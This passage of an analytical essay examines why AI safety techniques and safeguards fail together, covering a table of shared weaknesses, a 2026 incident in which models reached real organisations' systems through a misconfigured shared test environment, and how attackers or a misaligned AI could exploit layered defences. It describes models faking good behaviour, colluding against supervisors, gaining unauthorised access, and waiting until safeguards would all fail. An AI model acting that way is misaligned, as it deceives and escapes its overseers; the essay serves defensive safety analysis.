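| Developers won't accept the cost of safety, in money or performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start to fake good behaviour early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AIs collude against the people supervising them | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
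| Training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly in general | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Models apply their safety training to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

Dung and Mai argued for these verdicts from published research. For example, they think RLHF would fail on extremely capable AI because human raters can't assess claims far beyond their own understanding. They suspect that debate, which is meant to help the judge, also has a limit, since a gorilla could not judge a debate between people. They did not measure how often any two techniques fail together, and they call their analysis exploratory.

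The most widely shared weakness is dangerous generalisation, which affects six of the seven techniques. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six weaknesses. RLHF has all of these except collusion, because its feedback comes from people. All three techniques are cheap and fit into the usual way of training language models, which Dung and Mai think explains much of the overlap. They conclude that relying on these three alone carries high risk.

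Scientist AI differs most clearly from RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation. Every definite entry for it in the table is the opposite of the entry for those two methods. Its main drawback is that such systems would probably be much less capable for the foreseeable future, so companies would have strong incentives to build something else. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop it.

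Iterated amplification appears to differ even more, with opposite verdicts on six of the seven conditions. However, Dung and Mai's text contradicts their table here. They write that AIs working on separate subtasks could deceive people or collude, but the table marks the technique as having neither weakness. Two smaller inconsistencies are that extreme capability is a weakness of Scientist AI in the text but unclear in the table, and that one passage omits dangerous generalisation from the weaknesses of representation engineering.

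A condition threatens a whole set of techniques only if it could defeat every one of them. In the table, five conditions could defeat all three of RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation. Adding representation engineering leaves two, faked good behaviour and dangerous generalisation. Adding debate leaves only dangerous generalisation, and adding Scientist AI removes that as well. A carefully chosen addition can therefore remove far more of these shared threats than another method of the same type.

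It is uncertain whether developers can combine all of these techniques. Representation engineering works with existing training methods. But Scientist AI needs a new way of training, and nobody has shown that debate can be built into a leading general-purpose model. A developer who rejects the most resource-intensive technique would be left with the less demanding ones, which share weaknesses.

An empty list of shared conditions would not prove independence either, because Dung and Mai considered only seven conditions and did not estimate how likely any of them is. Suppose that two techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time overall and 60 per cent of the time under one shared condition, and that their failures are independent of each other both when the condition holds and when it does not. If the condition has a probability of 10 per cent, both techniques fail with probability 0.038, nearly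 four times the 0.01 for full independence. If it has a probability of 1 per cent, both fail with probability 0.0125, although the entries in the table would be the same.

Counting weaknesses can also mislead someone comparing single techniques. One likely weakness may be worse than five unlikely ones, so Scientist AI's short list of weaknesses does not by itself show that it is safer than RLHF.

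Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail in familiar ways. Suppose a developer has a technique that fails 10 per cent of the time. Adding a second with the same failure rate, which fails in half the cases where the first does, would reduce the risk of both failing to 5 per cent. Adding instead a technique that fails 30 per cent of the time, but independently of the first, would reduce it to 3 per cent.

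The calculation with ten techniques also assumes that each one is enough to ensure safety by itself. This is questionable when several techniques train the same model, because later training can undo earlier training. In one experiment that Dung and Mai cite, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to behave badly in unrelated areas despite their earlier safety training. In another, three standard training methods together failed to remove a hidden behaviour that researchers had planted in a model. These experiments show that several methods can fail together, but not how often they would in normal use.

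*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect miss the same dangerous actions. Similar checks did so far more often than multiplying their individual miss rates would predict, while dissimilar checks did so about as often as predicted.

### One test environment and four developers

Safety measures can also share a weakness outside the model. In the summer of 2026, four leading AI developers disclosed that their models had gained access to real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. All four had used the same outside firm, Irregular, which tests models for security risks before release.

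| Developer | Public disclosure | How the developer learned of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | It reviewed its own test records from 23 July |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Irregular told it on 29 July |
| Meta | Week of 3 August | Irregular says it told the developers in late July |
| Google | 18 September | Irregular says it told the developers in late July |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) places all three incidents in or around Irregular's test environment. OpenAI (2026) described the same misconfiguration and wrote that Irregular had mentioned related incidents at other companies. Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all met "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Constantin's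 *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed this for Google too.

Constantin dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic's earliest were in April. Constantin also writes that Irregular informed all four developers, whereas Anthropic says it found its own cases on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. The two accounts are mostly compatible if Irregular then alerted the other three developers, which would fit with OpenAI hearing from Irregular two days later.

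Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three different ones. The accounts probably differ because the developers shared two problems to different degrees. Every case involved a test environment with an internet connection that should not have been open. Several also involved a scenario with a made-up company whose name happened to match a real web address.

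The open connection mattered so much because several protections depended on the same false belief, that the test machines could not reach the internet. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the connection. Nobody had properly checked for one, and nobody was monitoring the test records closely enough to notice when the machines went online. The instructions also told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so the models were relying on false information when they applied their safety training.

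The developers had also deliberately switched off the safeguards, which Semafor reports they do in such tests to measure a model's full abilities. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened, and that testing without them is safe only if the test environment is properly sealed.

The remaining safety measures were isolation from the internet, safety training and live monitoring. If each failed independently in 10 per cent of tests, all three would fail together in one test in 1,000. If a single misunderstanding disabled all three in 1 per cent of tests, they would fail together at least ten times as often.

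An open connection rarely led to a breach, which made the fault hard to find. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. A random check of 5,000 runs would have had about an 80 per cent chance of missing all six. Irregular adds that monitoring is difficult because even a properly contained test is full of activity that looks like an attack, so existing tools flag most of what the models are supposed to do.

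Constantin concludes that the breaches reflect one supplier's mistake more than four developers losing control of their models. This is right about the number of separate causes, and anyone who counts the four disclosures as independent evidence will overestimate how often test environments fail. But the open connection did harm only because the models could use it to break into real systems. Irregular writes that most leading models could easily exploit the target, so the developers had this ability in common too.

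Other incidents that summer had different causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access in its tests. Like Irregular's tests, though, the institute's combined internet access with weakened safeguards. OpenAI also treats the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as separate.

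Sharing a supplier can make it less likely that at least one developer has such a breach, but far more likely that all of them do. Suppose that each of four developers has a 1 per cent chance of a breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the probability that at least one developer has one is 3.9 per cent, and the probability that all four do is one in 100 million. If every breach comes from the shared supplier and affects all four, both probabilities are 1 per cent. The higher chance of a breach at all four is worst for protections that rely on the developers failing separately, such as having one company catch dangers that another has missed.

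A common supplier can also help spread a discovery. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own tests, and within about a week Irregular had alerted OpenAI to the fault in its environment. Irregular could then repair the fault for all its customers at once. If each developer had used a different firm with a different fault, one company's discovery would have been less useful to the others.

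Outsiders had no reliable way to tell how far the problem extended. In early August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether any other clients were affected. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* dates Irregular's account to the middle of that month. In the summary at the top of the account, Irregular says it waited for public comments from all the relevant customers, but Google's confirmation came five weeks later, so either Irregular revised the summary afterwards or the summary was wrong. A critic told The Record that outside readers could not check anything in the account.

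Anthropic and Irregular both recommend more defence in depth. Anthropic lists measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet and monitoring tests as they run. Irregular plans several layers of detection and more human review. Neither company estimates how likely the new layers are to fail together. Checks based on what the machines can actually reach would protect against this fault better than checks based on the test's description.

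### Opponents who look for gaps

The probabilities so far describe failures that happen by chance. An attacker can choose when and how to cause a failure, for example by disabling a pump while its backup is under repair. A misaligned AI might also choose its moment and method, and two of Dung and Mai's seven conditions, faked good behaviour and collusion, involve AIs that work against their safeguards.

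If four independent layers each miss one dangerous input in ten, then on average one dangerous input in 10,000 gets past all four. But an attacker can keep trying, and 10,000 random attempts have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates measures how hard a system is to defeat only if an attacker can't work on one layer at a time. An attacker who learns from failed attempts may need far fewer attempts than the product suggests. For example, a thief who can tell only whether the whole combination is right may have to try all 10,000 combinations of a four-digit lock, but needs at most 40 tries if each wheel clicks at its correct digit.

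Rare shared weaknesses are also much more dangerous when someone is looking for them. If a condition makes every layer fail but arises by chance only once in a billion uses, it adds almost nothing to the risk of an accident. But an attacker who discovers it may be able to produce it at will. Yang therefore warns that low joint failure rates on a fixed set of test cases don't show how well the checks would resist someone who adapts to them.

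The main reply is that layers still help because attempts cost time and may give the attacker away. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s and exposes the attacker with probability d, and that otherwise the attacker tries again. Only the attempt that ends the contest matters, so the attacker eventually succeeds with probability

s / (s + d).

The table shows the result if each layer independently stops nine attempts in ten and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the attacker.

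| Layers | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that the attacker succeeds before exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 91% |
| 2 | 1% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1% |

The attacker will probably get through one layer before anyone notices, but with four layers will almost certainly be detected first. Without detection, an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually get through all four. If each new layer also has its own alarm, d rises and the defenders do better still.

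The benefit depends on the layers being different. An attempt that gets past one layer will often get past a similar one, so adding a similar layer hardly reduces s. Getting past a different layer takes new knowledge and more attempts. Defenders also have to act on their alarms, and an attacker who can practise unobserved on a copy of the system can keep d close to zero until the real attempt.

An AI that fakes good behaviour is a harder problem because it might not try anything until it expected to succeed, which would leave no failed attempts to detect. But it would have to know which safeguards it faced and judge correctly that all of them would fail, which is more difficult if the safeguards are diverse and it can't observe some of them. It might wait indefinitely, or misjudge its chances and be caught. Diverse layers should therefore offer more protection against an AI that knows little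 about them than against one that helped write their code.
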